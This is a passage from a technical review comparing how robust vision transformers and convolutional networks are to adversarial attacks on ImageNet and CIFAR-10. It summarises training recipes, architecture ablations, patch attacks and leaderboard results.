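where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. They have similar values but different slopes near zero. When $x$ moves from −0.1 to 0.1, the slope of the ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, while the slope of the GELU rises from about 0.42 to 0.58. An attack during training follows slopes like these to find a damaging perturbation, and the network then adjusts its weights with gradients that depend on the same slopes. Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which the ReLU's abrupt change weakened adversarial training and smooth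 substitutes improved it.

They describe the result as a convolutional network matching a transformer once it adopts the transformer's training recipe. But an activation function is part of the network's design, and the ResNet kept its own optimiser and augmentation. The experiment therefore shows that a design difference other than self-attention can explain the eight-point gap, not that training explains it.

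The match is also less exact than the AutoAttack scores imply. A difference of 0.01 points is five images out of 50,000, and retraining either model from a different random start could easily change its score by more than that. The result suggests that these two models are roughly equally robust at this budget.

### Patches and other altered images

Bai and colleagues also tested models without adversarial training against the Texture Patch Attack, which covers up to a tenth of the image with a few patches of texture optimised to cause misclassification. With four patches, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%.

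Augmentation accounted for this gap. The ResNet kept 48.6% when trained with all three of DeiT-S's augmentations. With CutMix alone it kept 49.1%, probably because training on images with pasted rectangles teaches a network to cope with foreign patches. The best combination, CutMix with RandAugment, gave 52.4%. This ResNet also did better than DeiT-S when the attack used ten patches, keeping 34.5% against 28.9%. These results are for one general-purpose patch attack, and attacks designed around a ViT's patches may affect the two kinds differently.

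The same approach did not remove every difference between the models. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers often get wrong, DeiT-S classified 12.2% correctly, while the ResNet reached only 6.3% with the best recipe that Bai and colleagues found for it. A ResNet they trained to reproduce DeiT-S's outputs reached 5.2%. On these photographs, the architecture seems to make a difference that the training recipe cannot make up for. An advantage on difficult natural images is therefore no reason to expect one under attack.

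### How far a ViT's robustness depends on the recipe

Adversarial training could produce better models than Bai and colleagues' DeiT-S. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) argued that the usual recipe for ViTs suits ordinary training but gives a false impression of how they perform in adversarial training. They worked mainly with XCiT, a relative of the ViT that computes attention weights between features instead of tokens and uses small convolutions to pass information between neighbouring patches.

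With the usual recipe, the 26-million-weight XCiT-S12 kept 28.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 35.5% for the ResNet with GELUs. To find a better recipe, Debenedetti and colleagues trained 32 models on 100 of ImageNet's classes. They tried all sixteen combinations of MixUp, CutMix, RandAugment and Random Erasing, which blanks out part of an image. Robust accuracy on this smaller task was 39.2% with none of them and 35.4% with all four. Clean accuracy was also higher without them, at 66.8% compared with 56.6%.

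Their final recipe has three changes, which they then tested one after another on all 1,000 classes:

- Raising the perturbation budget gradually from zero over the first ten epochs took XCiT-S12 from 28.7% to 29.4%.
- Cutting augmentation back to random crops, flips and colour changes took it to 38.8%.
- Increasing weight decay tenfold took it to 41.8%.

Robustness improved without a loss of clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images), which rose slightly over the three steps, from 71.7% to 72.3%. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that adversarial perturbations already restrain the network so strongly that heavy augmentation only makes learning harder. In ordinary training, by contrast, XCiT-S12 had higher clean accuracy with the usual recipe (80.5%) than with the light one (79.0%).

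The light recipe also helped other architectures. The table gives their accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Model | How it mixes positions | Weights | Usual recipe | Light recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | Self-attention | 22M | 32.7% | 37.9% |
| XCiT-S12 | Attention between features, with convolutions | 26M | 28.7% | 41.8% |
| PoolFormer-M12 | Averages of neighbouring positions | 22M | 34.1% | 34.7% |
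| ConvNeXt-T | Convolution | 29M | 0.1% (training failed) | 44.4% |

(PoolFormer kept its usual weight decay because its training failed with the higher value.)

Apparently minor training choices can change DeiT-S's robustness score considerably. Bai and colleagues' training failed when they used full augmentation from the start. Debenedetti and colleagues reached 32.7% with their own version of that recipe, and they think the difference came from increasing the learning rate over the first ten epochs instead of five. Bai and colleagues' gradual augmentation gave 35.5%, and the light recipe gave 37.9%. These three scores place DeiT-S below, level with and above the ResNet with GELUs, respectively.

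The attack used during training matters too. Debenedetti and colleagues first trained XCiT-L12, a model with 104 million weights, on one-step attacks, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 43.8%. When they trained the same model on two-step attacks, its accuracy was 47.6%. After one-step training, it had scored higher than the smaller XCiT-M12 under ten-step PGD but lower under the stronger AutoAttack.

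### Pre-training, optimisers and the data set

Mo, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers*, studied adversarial training mostly on two smaller tasks, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (a set of ten ImageNet classes), with a budget of 8/255. Unlike Bai and colleagues, they usually started with models that had already undergone ordinary training on ImageNet.

Pre-training ViTs before adversarial training raised their accuracy under AutoAttack by about 16 points on average compared with adversarial training from scratch. Without pre-training, ViT-B reached only about 30% robust accuracy even on its own training images, so the problem was underfitting. Pre-training on the larger ImageNet-21k gave no further benefit.

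Gradient clipping was just as important. It shortens the weight gradient whenever its length exceeds a limit, which prevents a single large update from ruining the network. Without clipping, gradients grew very large early in training, and both ViT-B and DeiT-S ended at 10%, the score from random guessing among ten classes. With clipping, they reached 48.3% and 47.3% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Clipping made almost no difference to ResNet-50, which scored 49.0% without it and 49.2% with it.

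The groups' advice also conflicts on the optimizer and on data augmentation. Mo and colleagues got better results with SGD than with AdamW in nearly all their comparisons. On CIFAR-10, ViT-B reached 49.1% with the best SGD schedule and 46.8% with the best AdamW schedule. Bai and colleagues had found that DeiT-S did much worse with the ResNet's recipe, which includes SGD. Mo and colleagues also recommend CutMix and MixUp, which Debenedetti and colleagues removed. Pre-training and clipping may have made SGD workable, and augmentation probably helps more on a small data set, but none of these experiments isolates the cause.

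All three groups found that ViTs benefit from an easier start to training. Bai and colleagues increased the augmentation gradually, and Debenedetti and colleagues increased the perturbation budget. Mo and colleagues weakened the attack during the early epochs by ignoring some of the gradient through the attention layers and removing the perturbation from randomly chosen patches. On the full ImageNet at 4/255, these changes raised ViT-B's accuracy under AutoAttack from 28.8% to 34.6%. This is below the 37.9% that Debenedetti and colleagues got from DeiT-S, which has about a quarter as many weights. Mo and colleagues trained adversarially for only ten epochs to save time.

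Mo and colleagues compared Swin, a transformer with local attention windows, with convolutional networks of roughly the same size. Which architecture scored higher under AutoAttack at 8/255 depended on the data set.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 49.0% | 61.0% |
| Swin-Ti | 44.0% | 71.8% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 51.3% | 62.0% |
| Swin-S | 44.9% | 73.8% |

Mo and colleagues suspect that transformers adapt poorly to CIFAR-10's small images. On Imagenette, Swin had a large lead, but self-attention in general did not, because DeiT-S scored only 63.4%. Mo and colleagues also trained the transformers with a recipe they had optimised for them, while leaving the convolutional networks on their default settings.

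Their comparison on the full ImageNet is weaker. Swin-B scored 38.6%, just above the 38.1% of the best convolutional network on RobustBench at the time. But Swin-B's training used weakened attacks early on, and the convolutional network's did not. Without them, Swin-B scored 37.9%.

### The same objective without labels

In self-supervised learning, a network learns from images without labels. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared ResNets and ViTs trained with the same self-supervised objective. One objective was MoCoV3, in which the network learns to produce similar outputs for two altered copies of a photograph and different outputs for different photographs. The other was DINO, in which one copy of the network learns to match the output of a second copy, whose weights are a running average of the first one's.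 Neither objective involves adversarial training. A linear classifier then used each network's learned features to classify ImageNet images.

Çağatan and colleagues ran 18 attacks that compute a separate perturbation for each image and 16 that compute one universal perturbation for all images. They averaged the accuracy over all 34 attacks and compared it with the clean accuracy. A drop of 50% means a model lost half of its clean accuracy on average.

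| Objective | Model | Size compared with ResNet-50 | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCoV3 | ResNet-50 | Same | 46% |
| MoCoV3 | ViT | Similar | 61% |
| MoCoV3 | ViT-B | About four times | 51% |
| DINO | ResNet-50 | Same | 55% |
| DINO | ViT-B | About four times | 42% |

The ViT was less robust than the ResNet when both were trained with MoCoV3, but more robust when both were trained with DINO. The pattern was the same under the universal perturbations. The MoCoV3 ResNet lost 36% of its accuracy and the ViT of similar size lost 64%, while the DINO ResNet lost 44% and the DINO ViT-B lost 38%.

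The MoCoV3 half of this result is the stronger one, since even a ViT with four times as many weights did worse than the ResNet. In the DINO half, ViT-B's larger size may explain some or all of its advantage. Çağatan and colleagues also used published models, which may have differed in optimiser, augmentation or number of epochs even when they shared an objective. The number of epochs probably isn't the main cause, at least for MoCoV3. Longer training raised the ResNet's average accuracy under universal perturbations from 41% to 48%, which is much smaller than the gap between that 48% and the similar-sized ViT's 26%.

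A more serious problem is that the average combines very strong attacks with very weak ones. The MoCoV3 ResNet's accuracy fell from 74.6% on clean images to 72.6% when the attack could change only one pixel, and to 0.02% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. The DINO ResNet scored 72.8% and 0% under the same two attacks. By AutoAttack's all-or-nothing standard, both ResNets would score close to zero. The averages therefore measure accuracy under a mixture of mostly imperfect attacks. Çağatan and colleagues also had to adapt some universal attacks designed for convolutional networks before using them on ViTs, which may have made the attacks weaker or stronger.

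Changing the training objective had as large an effect as changing the architecture. Three successive versions of MoCo, all with a ResNet-50, had average drops of 71%, 52% and 46%. A claim that one architecture is more robust therefore needs to hold across several training methods, and in this experiment it didn't hold across two.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Shao and colleagues had avoided using the same training recipe for both architectures because it might favour one of them, and Bai and colleagues' results show how much the choice of recipe matters. The table gives accuracy after adversarial training, measured under a 100-step PGD attack at 4/255.

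| Model | ResNet's recipe | DeiT-S's recipe |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLUs | 32.3% | Training unstable or failed |
| ResNet-50 with GELUs | 40.3% | Not reported |
| DeiT-S | 31.9% | 40.3% |

The ResNet with GELUs is eight points ahead of DeiT-S when both use the ResNet's training recipe, but the ordinary ResNet cannot be trained reliably with DeiT-S's recipe. The two models are equal only when each has its own optimiser and augmentation. If both had been trained with identical settings, the choice of settings would have determined which model came out ahead.

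The alternative is to compare each architecture at its best. For an architecture $a$ and a set of recipes $\mathcal{R}$, the score to compare is

$$R(a) = \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \mathrm{Acc}(a, r),$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(a, r)$ is the robust accuracy of $a$ after training with recipe $r$. Both architectures should have the same $\mathcal{R}$, but each may do best with a different member of it. In practice nobody can try every recipe, so the number of trials also has to be equal. The best of 32 attempts will usually beat the best of two, even if the architectures are equally good. Debenedetti and colleagues searched extensively for a recipe that suited XCiT and took the ResNet's score from Bai and colleagues, so their comparison of those two models favours XCiT. The search should also use separate images from the final test, or the architecture with more trials can profit from chance.

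The convolutional and self-attention models should be trained on the same images, including any used for pre-training, and should have a similar number of weights and use a similar amount of computation. Both should be trained and tested with the same perturbation budget and equally strong attacks. Training each model several times would show how much of any difference in their results is due to chance.

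Someone choosing a classifier to use can compare complete models, each with whatever activation function works best for it. But testing whether self-attention itself makes a classifier robust requires giving both models the same activation function, normalisation and first layer, as well as the same training.

The light recipe can be used to test the objection that shared settings favour one side. Debenedetti and colleagues developed it on a transformer, so any bias should have helped the transformers. Yet ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, scored 44.4% with it, ahead of XCiT-S12 at 41.8% and DeiT-S at 37.9%. The three models need similar amounts of computation, although ConvNeXt-T has slightly more weights. When Debenedetti and colleagues trained and tested the models with an $L_2$ budget of 3.0, the order was the same, with scores of 41.4%, 39.9% and 36.2%, so convolution was evidently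 not a handicap here. But ConvNeXt borrows several features from transformers, including the GELU and layer normalisation, so we cannot tell from these results which part of its design made it more robust than DeiT-S.

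## Changing one component at a time

ConvNeXt is a useful test case because it has much of a transformer's design but no self-attention. Its designers started from a ResNet and altered it until it resembled Swin, a transformer with local attention windows, but kept convolutions as the only way to combine information across positions. In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, Croce and Hein (2022) retraced those alterations and adversarially trained each intermediate network, so they could see which components affected robustness.

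### From ResNet to ConvNeXt

Every network had ordinary training, then 16 epochs of adversarial training on a one-step attack at 4/255. The optimiser and settings stayed the same. Croce and Hein then attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with AutoAttack's two versions of PGD, once with the $L_\infty$ budget from training and once with an $L_2$ budget not used in training. They give the $L_2$ budget as 0.5, probably a misprint for 2, because a later study using 2 measured almost the same accuracy for three of the same published models.

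They began with four changes to ResNet-50:

- **Stage ratio:** the network has 3, 3, 9 and 3 blocks at its four resolutions, instead of 3, 4, 6 and 3.
- **Activation:** GELUs replace the ReLUs.
- **Depthwise convolution:** each filter covers a single feature of the previous layer instead of all of them. This saves weights, so Croce and Hein made the layers 1.5 times as wide to compensate.
- **Patch stem:** the stem, or first stage of processing, cuts the image into separate 4×4 patches, much as a ViT does with larger ones. It replaces the ResNet's overlapping filters.

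| Change to ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Under $L_\infty$ attack | Under $L_2$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 28.1% | 16.7% |
| Stage ratio | 62.0% | 27.5% | 18.5% |
| GELU | 61.8% | 29.6% | 13.6% |
| Depthwise convolution | 63.0% | 28.5% | 19.6% |
| Patch stem | 61.4% | 27.4% | 35.4% |
| Patch stem and depthwise convolution | 63.4% | 29.1% | 36.9% |
| Patch stem and GELU | 64.4% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
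| Patch stem, GELU and depthwise convolution | 64.6% | 35.0% | 38.2% |

On its own, no change moved $L_\infty$ accuracy by more than 1.5 points, which could be chance with 1,000 images. But the patch stem and the GELU together added 5.3 points. Their separate effects were −0.7 and +1.5, so the combination gained 4.5 points more than their sum:

$$5.3 - (-0.7 + 1.5) = 4.5.$$

A component's value therefore depends on the rest of the network, and testing each change only once, on a plain ResNet, would have missed the most useful pair of changes. The value also seems to depend on how the network is trained. Bai and colleagues gained nine points by using GELUs in a ResNet-50, but they trained it adversarially for 100 epochs.

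Croce and Hein then added the remaining changes one after another. An inverted bottleneck makes each block wider in the middle instead of narrower. Layer Scale multiplies each feature of a block's output by a learned factor before adding it to the block's input.

| Step, added to all earlier ones | Under $L_\infty$ attack | Change | Under $L_2$ attack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch stem, GELU and depthwise convolution | 35.0% | | 38.2% | |
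| Stage ratio | 35.5% | +0.5 | 39.3% | +1.1 |
| Inverted bottleneck | 33.3% | −2.2 | 28.9% | −10.4 |
| Fewer activations and normalisations | 31.5% | −1.8 | 37.0% | +8.1 |
| Layer instead of batch normalisation | 34.0% | +2.5 | 39.2% | +2.2 |
| Separate layers for lowering the resolution | 34.4% | +0.4 | 37.7% | −1.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T without Layer Scale | 36.5% | +2.1 | 36.7% | −1.0 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.9% | +1.4 | 29.5% | −7.2 |

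Accuracy under $L_\infty$ attack rose by 9.8 points from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-T, and 6.9 of those points came from the patch stem, GELU and depthwise convolution. None of the steps involved self-attention. With ordinary training, the same changes made little difference to accuracy on clean images, which was 70.9% for ResNet-50 and 71.8% for ConvNeXt-T.

The gains persisted in longer training. After 100 epochs, a ResNet-50 with GELUs kept 36.7% accuracy under the $L_\infty$ attack, the ResNet with all three main changes kept 44.0%, and ConvNeXt-T kept 46.2%. Running the full AutoAttack set lowered these scores by at most 0.3 points. One-step training had failed at this length for the modified ResNet and ConvNeXt-T because they learned to withstand only the one-step attack. Croce and Hein therefore used up to three steps for the modified ResNet and up to two for ConvNeXt-T. They also retrained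 the ResNet-50 with two steps.

### Attacks that played no part in training

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change the network trained on, so Croce and Hein tested the 100-epoch networks, together with published transformers, on several other kinds. The $L_1$ attack can change values by up to a total of 75 on the 0-to-1 scale, for example by switching 75 values from 0 to 1 or by changing every value by about an eighth of a grey level. The $L_0$ attack can change 100 pixels in any way, and the frame attack can change a border two pixels wide.

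| Model | $L_\infty$ (trained) | $L_2$ | $L_1$ | $L_0$ | Frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with GELUs | 36.7% | 19.2% | 3.9% | 6.6% | 24.3% |
| ResNet-50 with three changes | 44.0% | 34.3% | 11.2% | 14.5% | 20.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 46.2% | 30.6% | 9.2% | 16.4% | 18.7% |
| DeiT-S | 35.6% | 40.1% | 21.7% | 24.5% | 25.8% |
| XCiT-S12 | 41.7% | 45.3% | 22.2% | 20.8% | 21.6% |

ConvNeXt-T was almost eleven points ahead of DeiT-S under the attack used in training, but behind it under the other four attacks in the table. DeiT-S's advantage under those four may not come from self-attention, because both transformers also start by dividing the image into patches, and adding a patch stem alone raised the plain ResNet's accuracy under the $L_2$ attack from 16.7% to 35.4%.

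Croce and Hein conjecture that a patch stem helps because it works on small, separate groups of pixel values. For a group of $d$ values,

$$\|x\|_\infty \le \|x\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|x\|_\infty,$$

so the two measures of size can differ by a factor of at most $\sqrt{d}$. For a whole 224×224 image this factor is about 388, and for a 4×4 patch with 48 values it is about 7. Training against one kind of perturbation should then carry over better to the other.

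### A convolutional stem

The next experiment counts against that explanation. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, replaced the patch stem in three architectures with a convolutional stem, a short stack of overlapping filters with layer normalisation and a GELU after each layer. In a ViT, four such layers each halve the resolution, so the model still has 14 × 14 tokens. ConvNeXt needs only two layers. The new stem adds 0.7 million weights to ViT-S, which has 22.1 million, and almost none to ConvNeXt-T.

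Singh and colleagues trained ConvNeXt, ViT and isotropic ConvNeXt against a two-step attack with perturbations of up to 4/255, then tested them with AutoAttack on 5,000 images. Isotropic ConvNeXt has the 16×16 patches and identical blocks of a ViT, but uses depthwise convolutions instead of self-attention. The basic training recipe ran for 50 epochs from random weights, with random crops as the only augmentation. The full recipe ran for 300 epochs from a model with ordinary ImageNet training, with heavy augmentation.

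| Model | $L_\infty$, basic | $L_\infty$, full | $L_2$, basic | $L_2$, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% | 48.6% | 28.9% | 38.0% |
| with convolutional stem | 37.6% | 49.5% | 40.2% | 48.4% |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7% | 44.2% | 20.8% | 36.6% |
| with convolutional stem | 33.5% | 45.9% | 40.0% | 49.2% |
| ViT-S | 31.8% | 44.0% | 35.5% | 37.5% |
| with convolutional stem | 34.4% | 48.1% | 39.2% | 50.4% |

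With the basic recipe, the convolutional stem added between 0.5 and 2.6 points under the $L_\infty$ attack and between 3.7 and 19.2 under the $L_2$ attack. The $L_2$ gains are evidence against the idea that separate patches protect a network from $L_2$ perturbations, because the convolutional stem replaces those patches with overlapping filters. Singh and colleagues consider the reason for the improvement an open question. They found a similar pattern in InternImage, a newer network designed with a convolutional stem. Giving it a patch stem left its $L_\infty$ robustness intact but made it weaker against $L_1$ and $L_2$ attacks.

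The effect of the stem is harder to isolate with the full recipe. No published weights existed for models with the new stem, so Singh and colleagues gave these models 100 further epochs of ordinary training before the adversarial training. Some of the ViT's 4.1-point gain under the $L_\infty$ attack may come from the extra training.

The training recipe mattered more than the stem, raising $L_\infty$ accuracy by 11.5 to 13.7 points in all six models. The recipe may also explain part of the disagreement over augmentation between Debenedetti and colleagues, who removed most of it, and Mo and colleagues, who recommended it for pre-trained models. When Singh and colleagues tried heavy augmentation on a ConvNeXt with random starting weights, training failed. When they started from a well-trained classifier, heavy augmentation added 4.9 points to ConvNeXt-T but only 0.1 to ViT-S, which needed the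 longer training to benefit.

### Self-attention against convolution in the same layout

Isotropic ConvNeXt and ViT-S provide the most direct test of self-attention because they have the same patches, block arrangement and training, and almost the same number of weights. With patch stems, their $L_\infty$ accuracy differed by 0.1 points under the basic recipe and 0.2 under the full one. With convolutional stems, the ViT was ahead by 0.9 and 2.2 points respectively.

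Under the $L_2$ attack, the ViT with a patch stem led by almost 15 points after basic training, but by less than one point after full training. So self-attention may give a small advantage with the right stem, and some wider protection when the training is poor. Both effects are much smaller than the roughly 12 points that both models gained from a better training recipe.

The ordinary ConvNeXt-T was 4.4 points ahead of its isotropic version under the full recipe, although both use convolutions. The ordinary version has more weights (28.6 million against 22.3 million), starts with smaller patches and lowers the resolution in stages, as a ResNet does. Any of these differences could explain the gap. A ConvNeXt's advantage over a ViT of similar size is therefore weak evidence that convolution itself helps, because a similar gap exists between two convolutional designs.

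The comparison continued at larger sizes, with convolutional stems in all models. (The small models trained for 300 epochs, the medium ones for 50 and the large ones for 250.)

| Size | Model | Weights | $L_\infty$ | $L_2$ | $L_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | ConvNeXt-T | 28.6M | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| Small | ViT-S | 22.8M | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |
| Medium | ConvNeXt-S | 50.3M | 52.4% | 50.9% | 25.6% |
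| Medium | ViT-M | 39.5M | 48.8% | 50.6% | 28.1% |
| Large | ConvNeXt-B | 88.8M | 56.1% | 49.1% | 23.3% |
| Large | ViT-B | 87.1M | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |

At every size, ConvNeXt was more robust than ViT to the attack used in training, but its lead was only 1.5 points in the large pair, whose numbers of weights were the most similar. The large ViT was ahead by seven points against $L_2$ attacks and by nine against $L_1$ attacks. Singh and colleagues concluded that there was no clear winner. Someone who knows what kind of perturbation to expect might still have reason to prefer one.

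### The current rankings

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, lists the leaderboard models that anyone can download. The table below shows the best of these on ImageNet at 4/255 for several architectures, as of May 2026. The newest ImageNet entries date from 2024. The full leaderboard has a few more models, so the top score here isn't necessarily the record.

| Model | How it mixes positions | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
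|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | Self-attention in local windows | 78.6% | 59.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolution | 78.0% | 58.5% |
| Swin-B | Self-attention in local windows | 76.2% | 56.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | Convolution | 75.9% | 56.1% |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem | Self-attention | 76.3% | 54.7% |
| RaWideResNet-101-2 | Convolution | 73.4% | 48.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolution | 64.0% | 35.0% |

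A Swin transformer leads the list and the ordinary ResNet-50 is far behind, but the ResNet-50 is also much smaller than the leaders and dates from 2020, before most of the improvements in training. Pairs of models from a single study allow a fairer comparison. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023) contributed both Swin and ConvNeXt models to the list. Its Swin-L scored 59.6% and its ConvNeXt-L 58.5%, a difference of 54 images out of 5,000. Its Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, which have about 88 million weights each and were trained for 300 epochs on three-step attacks, scored 56.2% and 55.8%.

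Model size made a bigger difference than architecture in these pairs. Going from B to L added 3.4 points for Swin and 2.7 for ConvNeXt. Training made the biggest difference. The Swin-L models on the list range from 53.8% to 59.7%, and the Swin-B that Mo and colleagues trained for ten epochs scored 38.3%, almost 18 points below the best Swin-B.

Small changes in the test can also reverse the ranking of the top models. Reznik and colleagues measured 60.1% for the same ConvNeXt-L on their own selection of images, higher than any score on the list. Singh and colleagues gained 1.2 points for their ConvNeXt-B just by enlarging the test images from 224 to 256 pixels, although this gives the attacker more pixel values to change.

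Convolutional networks hold the top places on CIFAR-10, but differences in the amount of training data complicate the comparison. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) mentions that one record on the data set involved 50 million additional images. In April 2026 the leading model on RobustBench, the list that Croce and colleagues maintain, was a WideResNet-94-16, a very wide and deep ResNet trained with 300 million synthetic images. It scored 73.7% at 8/255. A smaller WideResNet-70-16 scored 57.1% without additional images and 65.9% with them, so extra data can add several points without any change of architecture. The best transformer on RobustBench, XCiT-L12, scored 57.6%, close to the WideResNet-70-16 without additional images. The CIFAR-10 ranking therefore doesn't show that convolution is better on small images, because the most heavily trained models are also convolutional.

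### A theory of adversarial training for ViTs

These results are all empirical, but a mathematical analysis could in principle settle whether self-attention helps. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves under what conditions adversarial training works for a much simplified ViT. Benign overfitting means a model fits its training data almost perfectly and still does well on new data.

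In their setting, an image is a set of $M$ patches and belongs to one of two classes. One patch contains the signal, a fixed vector $\mu_+$ or $\mu_-$ depending on the class. The two vectors are perpendicular and have the same length $\|\mu\|$. All other patches are random noise perpendicular to both. The model has one self-attention layer and a fixed linear output, and training adjusts only the queries, keys and values. The attacker may move every patch by up to $\tau$, and the proof assumes that training always finds the worst such change. The proof also requires a very large number of dimensions, small starting weights and a small learning rate.

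The result depends on the signal-to-noise ratio $\mathrm{SNR} = \|\mu\|/(\sigma\sqrt{d})$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of the noise and $d$ the number of values in a patch. If $\tau$ is small compared with the signal and the number of training images times $\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is large enough, the model fits its attacked training images almost perfectly, and its error on new attacked images is at most

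$$\exp\!\left(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\left(1-\frac{\tau}{\|\mu\|}\right)^2\right)$$

for some constant $C$. The bound gets weaker quickly as the budget grows. Suppose it is $e^{-8}$, or about 0.03%, with no attack. When $\tau$ is half the length of the signal, the exponent shrinks to a quarter and the bound is $e^{-2}$, or about 14%.

With a moderate budget, the perturbations prevent the ViT from learning its attention weights, so every patch keeps a weight of about $1/M$ and the ViT behaves like a linear model. It can still become robust, but it needs a stronger signal or more data, and training takes $M$ times as long. Once $\tau$ reaches $\|\mu\|$, the attacker can erase the signal, and every classifier has an error of at least 25%.

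Zhang and colleagues compare their training time with an earlier result for convolutional networks and find theirs much shorter. This comparison cannot rank the architectures, because the two proofs make different assumptions and each gives a sufficient training time, which may be longer than training actually takes. The error bound is also only an upper limit, so a ViT with a lower bound than a convolutional network could still make more errors. The theory establishes an advantage for working attention only over a ViT whose attention has stopped learning. The artificial images also lack the local structure that convolutional filters exploit, since they have no edges, textures or related neighbouring patches.

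## Attacks confined to one patch of the image

In a patch attack, the attacker may change pixels by any amount, but only inside one or a few small squares. Most of the attacks described so far could change every pixel, but only slightly. The altered square is usually visible and looks like coloured noise. It can still be a practical threat, because an attacker can print a patch and hold it in front of a camera.

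The attacked square usually measures 16×16 pixels, the size of one input patch in a standard ViT. It covers 256 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224×224 image, or about 0.5%. If it lines up with the ViT's grid, the attacker controls the entire input to one of the 196 image tokens and can't change the input to the rest. Under these conditions, ResNets are often harder to fool than ViTs, the reverse of what several studies found for small changes to the whole image.

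### One patch, with the same training

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, made the best-controlled comparison. They trained a ResNet-50 with exactly the same recipe as DeiT-S, and a ResNet-18 with the same recipe as DeiT-Ti, a smaller transformer with five million weights. The recipe came from DeiT's designers, so any bias should have favoured the transformers. DeiT-S classified 79.9% of clean images correctly and ResNet-50 78.8%.

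Gu and colleagues used LaVAN, a 2018 attack that fills the square with random noise and then adjusts the noise in small steps, here up to 10,000, to raise the model's loss. They also tested 15 kinds of ordinary image fault, such as noise and blur, on randomly chosen patches. The table gives the fooling rate, the share of images a model got wrong among those that both models in the pair had originally classified correctly.

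| Model | 32 faulty patches | 96 faulty patches | All 196 faulty | 1 adversarial patch | 2 adversarial patches | 4 adversarial patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3.7% | 18.2% | 49.8% | 30.6% | 59.3% | 87.2% |
| DeiT-S | 1.8% | 7.4% | 38.9% | 61.5% | 95.4% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | 6.8% | 31.6% | 61.3% | 39.4% | 73.8% | 96.1% |
| DeiT-Ti | 6.4% | 14.6% | 55.9% | 63.3% | 95.8% | 100% |

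The transformers were more robust to ordinary faults in the image, even when the faults covered half of it. Yet a single adversarial patch fooled DeiT-S twice as often as ResNet-50. The gap was wider in a targeted attack, where one patch produced the chosen wrong class on 24.9% of images for DeiT-S and 7.4% for ResNet-50. Successful attacks took an average of 294 steps against DeiT-S and 455 against ResNet-50.

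### Patch-Fool

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, designed an attack specifically for ViTs. It first chooses which patch to alter by adding up the attention that each patch receives from all tokens and heads in the fifth layer, and taking the patch with the highest total. It then looks for the contents of that patch that do most to achieve two aims: raising the usual cross-entropy loss, and drawing as much attention as possible to the patch in every layer. The quantity to maximise is

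$$L_{\text{CE}} + \alpha \sum_{l,h,i} a_p^{(l,h,i)},$$

where $a_p^{(l,h,i)}$ is the attention weight that token $i$ gives to patch $p$ in head $h$ of layer $l$, and $\alpha$ is 0.002. Where the two aims conflict, the attack drops the part of the attention gradient that would lower the cross-entropy. A ResNet has no attention weights, so against ResNets Fu and colleagues chose the patch with the largest average gradient and used the cross-entropy alone.

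The attacks targeted published models and used 2,500 ImageNet images. The table gives the accuracy of both kinds of model under attacks that used only the cross-entropy loss, with the best general method of choosing patches for each.

| Model | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 4.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 12.7% | 2.6% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| DeiT-S | 6.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
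| ResNet-50 | 24.0% | 6.7% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| DeiT-B | 22.1% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 22.6% | 7.4% | 2.6% | 1.3% |

Fu and colleagues also attacked the whole image, using 20 steps of PGD and a budget of about a quarter of a grey level. Under this attack, DeiT-S kept 53.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 35.0%. The ranking of the two models therefore reverses when the attacker switches from a faint change across the whole image to a strong one in a single square.

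In the largest pair, the two models had about the same accuracy when one patch was attacked. Adding the term that targets self-attention made the attack modestly stronger, lowering DeiT-B's accuracy from 22.1% to 19.0%. Without the correction for conflicting objectives, the same term made the attack far weaker, and DeiT-B's accuracy was 63.5%.

Two variants of the attack show when the ranking changes. In the first, Fu and colleagues let the attacker alter only 0.5% of the image, or about 250 pixels, and varied the number of patches over which the attacker could spread the changes.

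| Patches available | Altered pixels per patch | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 7.9% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 63 | 3.6% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 31 | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| 16 | 16 | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| 32 | 8 | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| All 196 | 1.3 | 3.6% | 0.2% |
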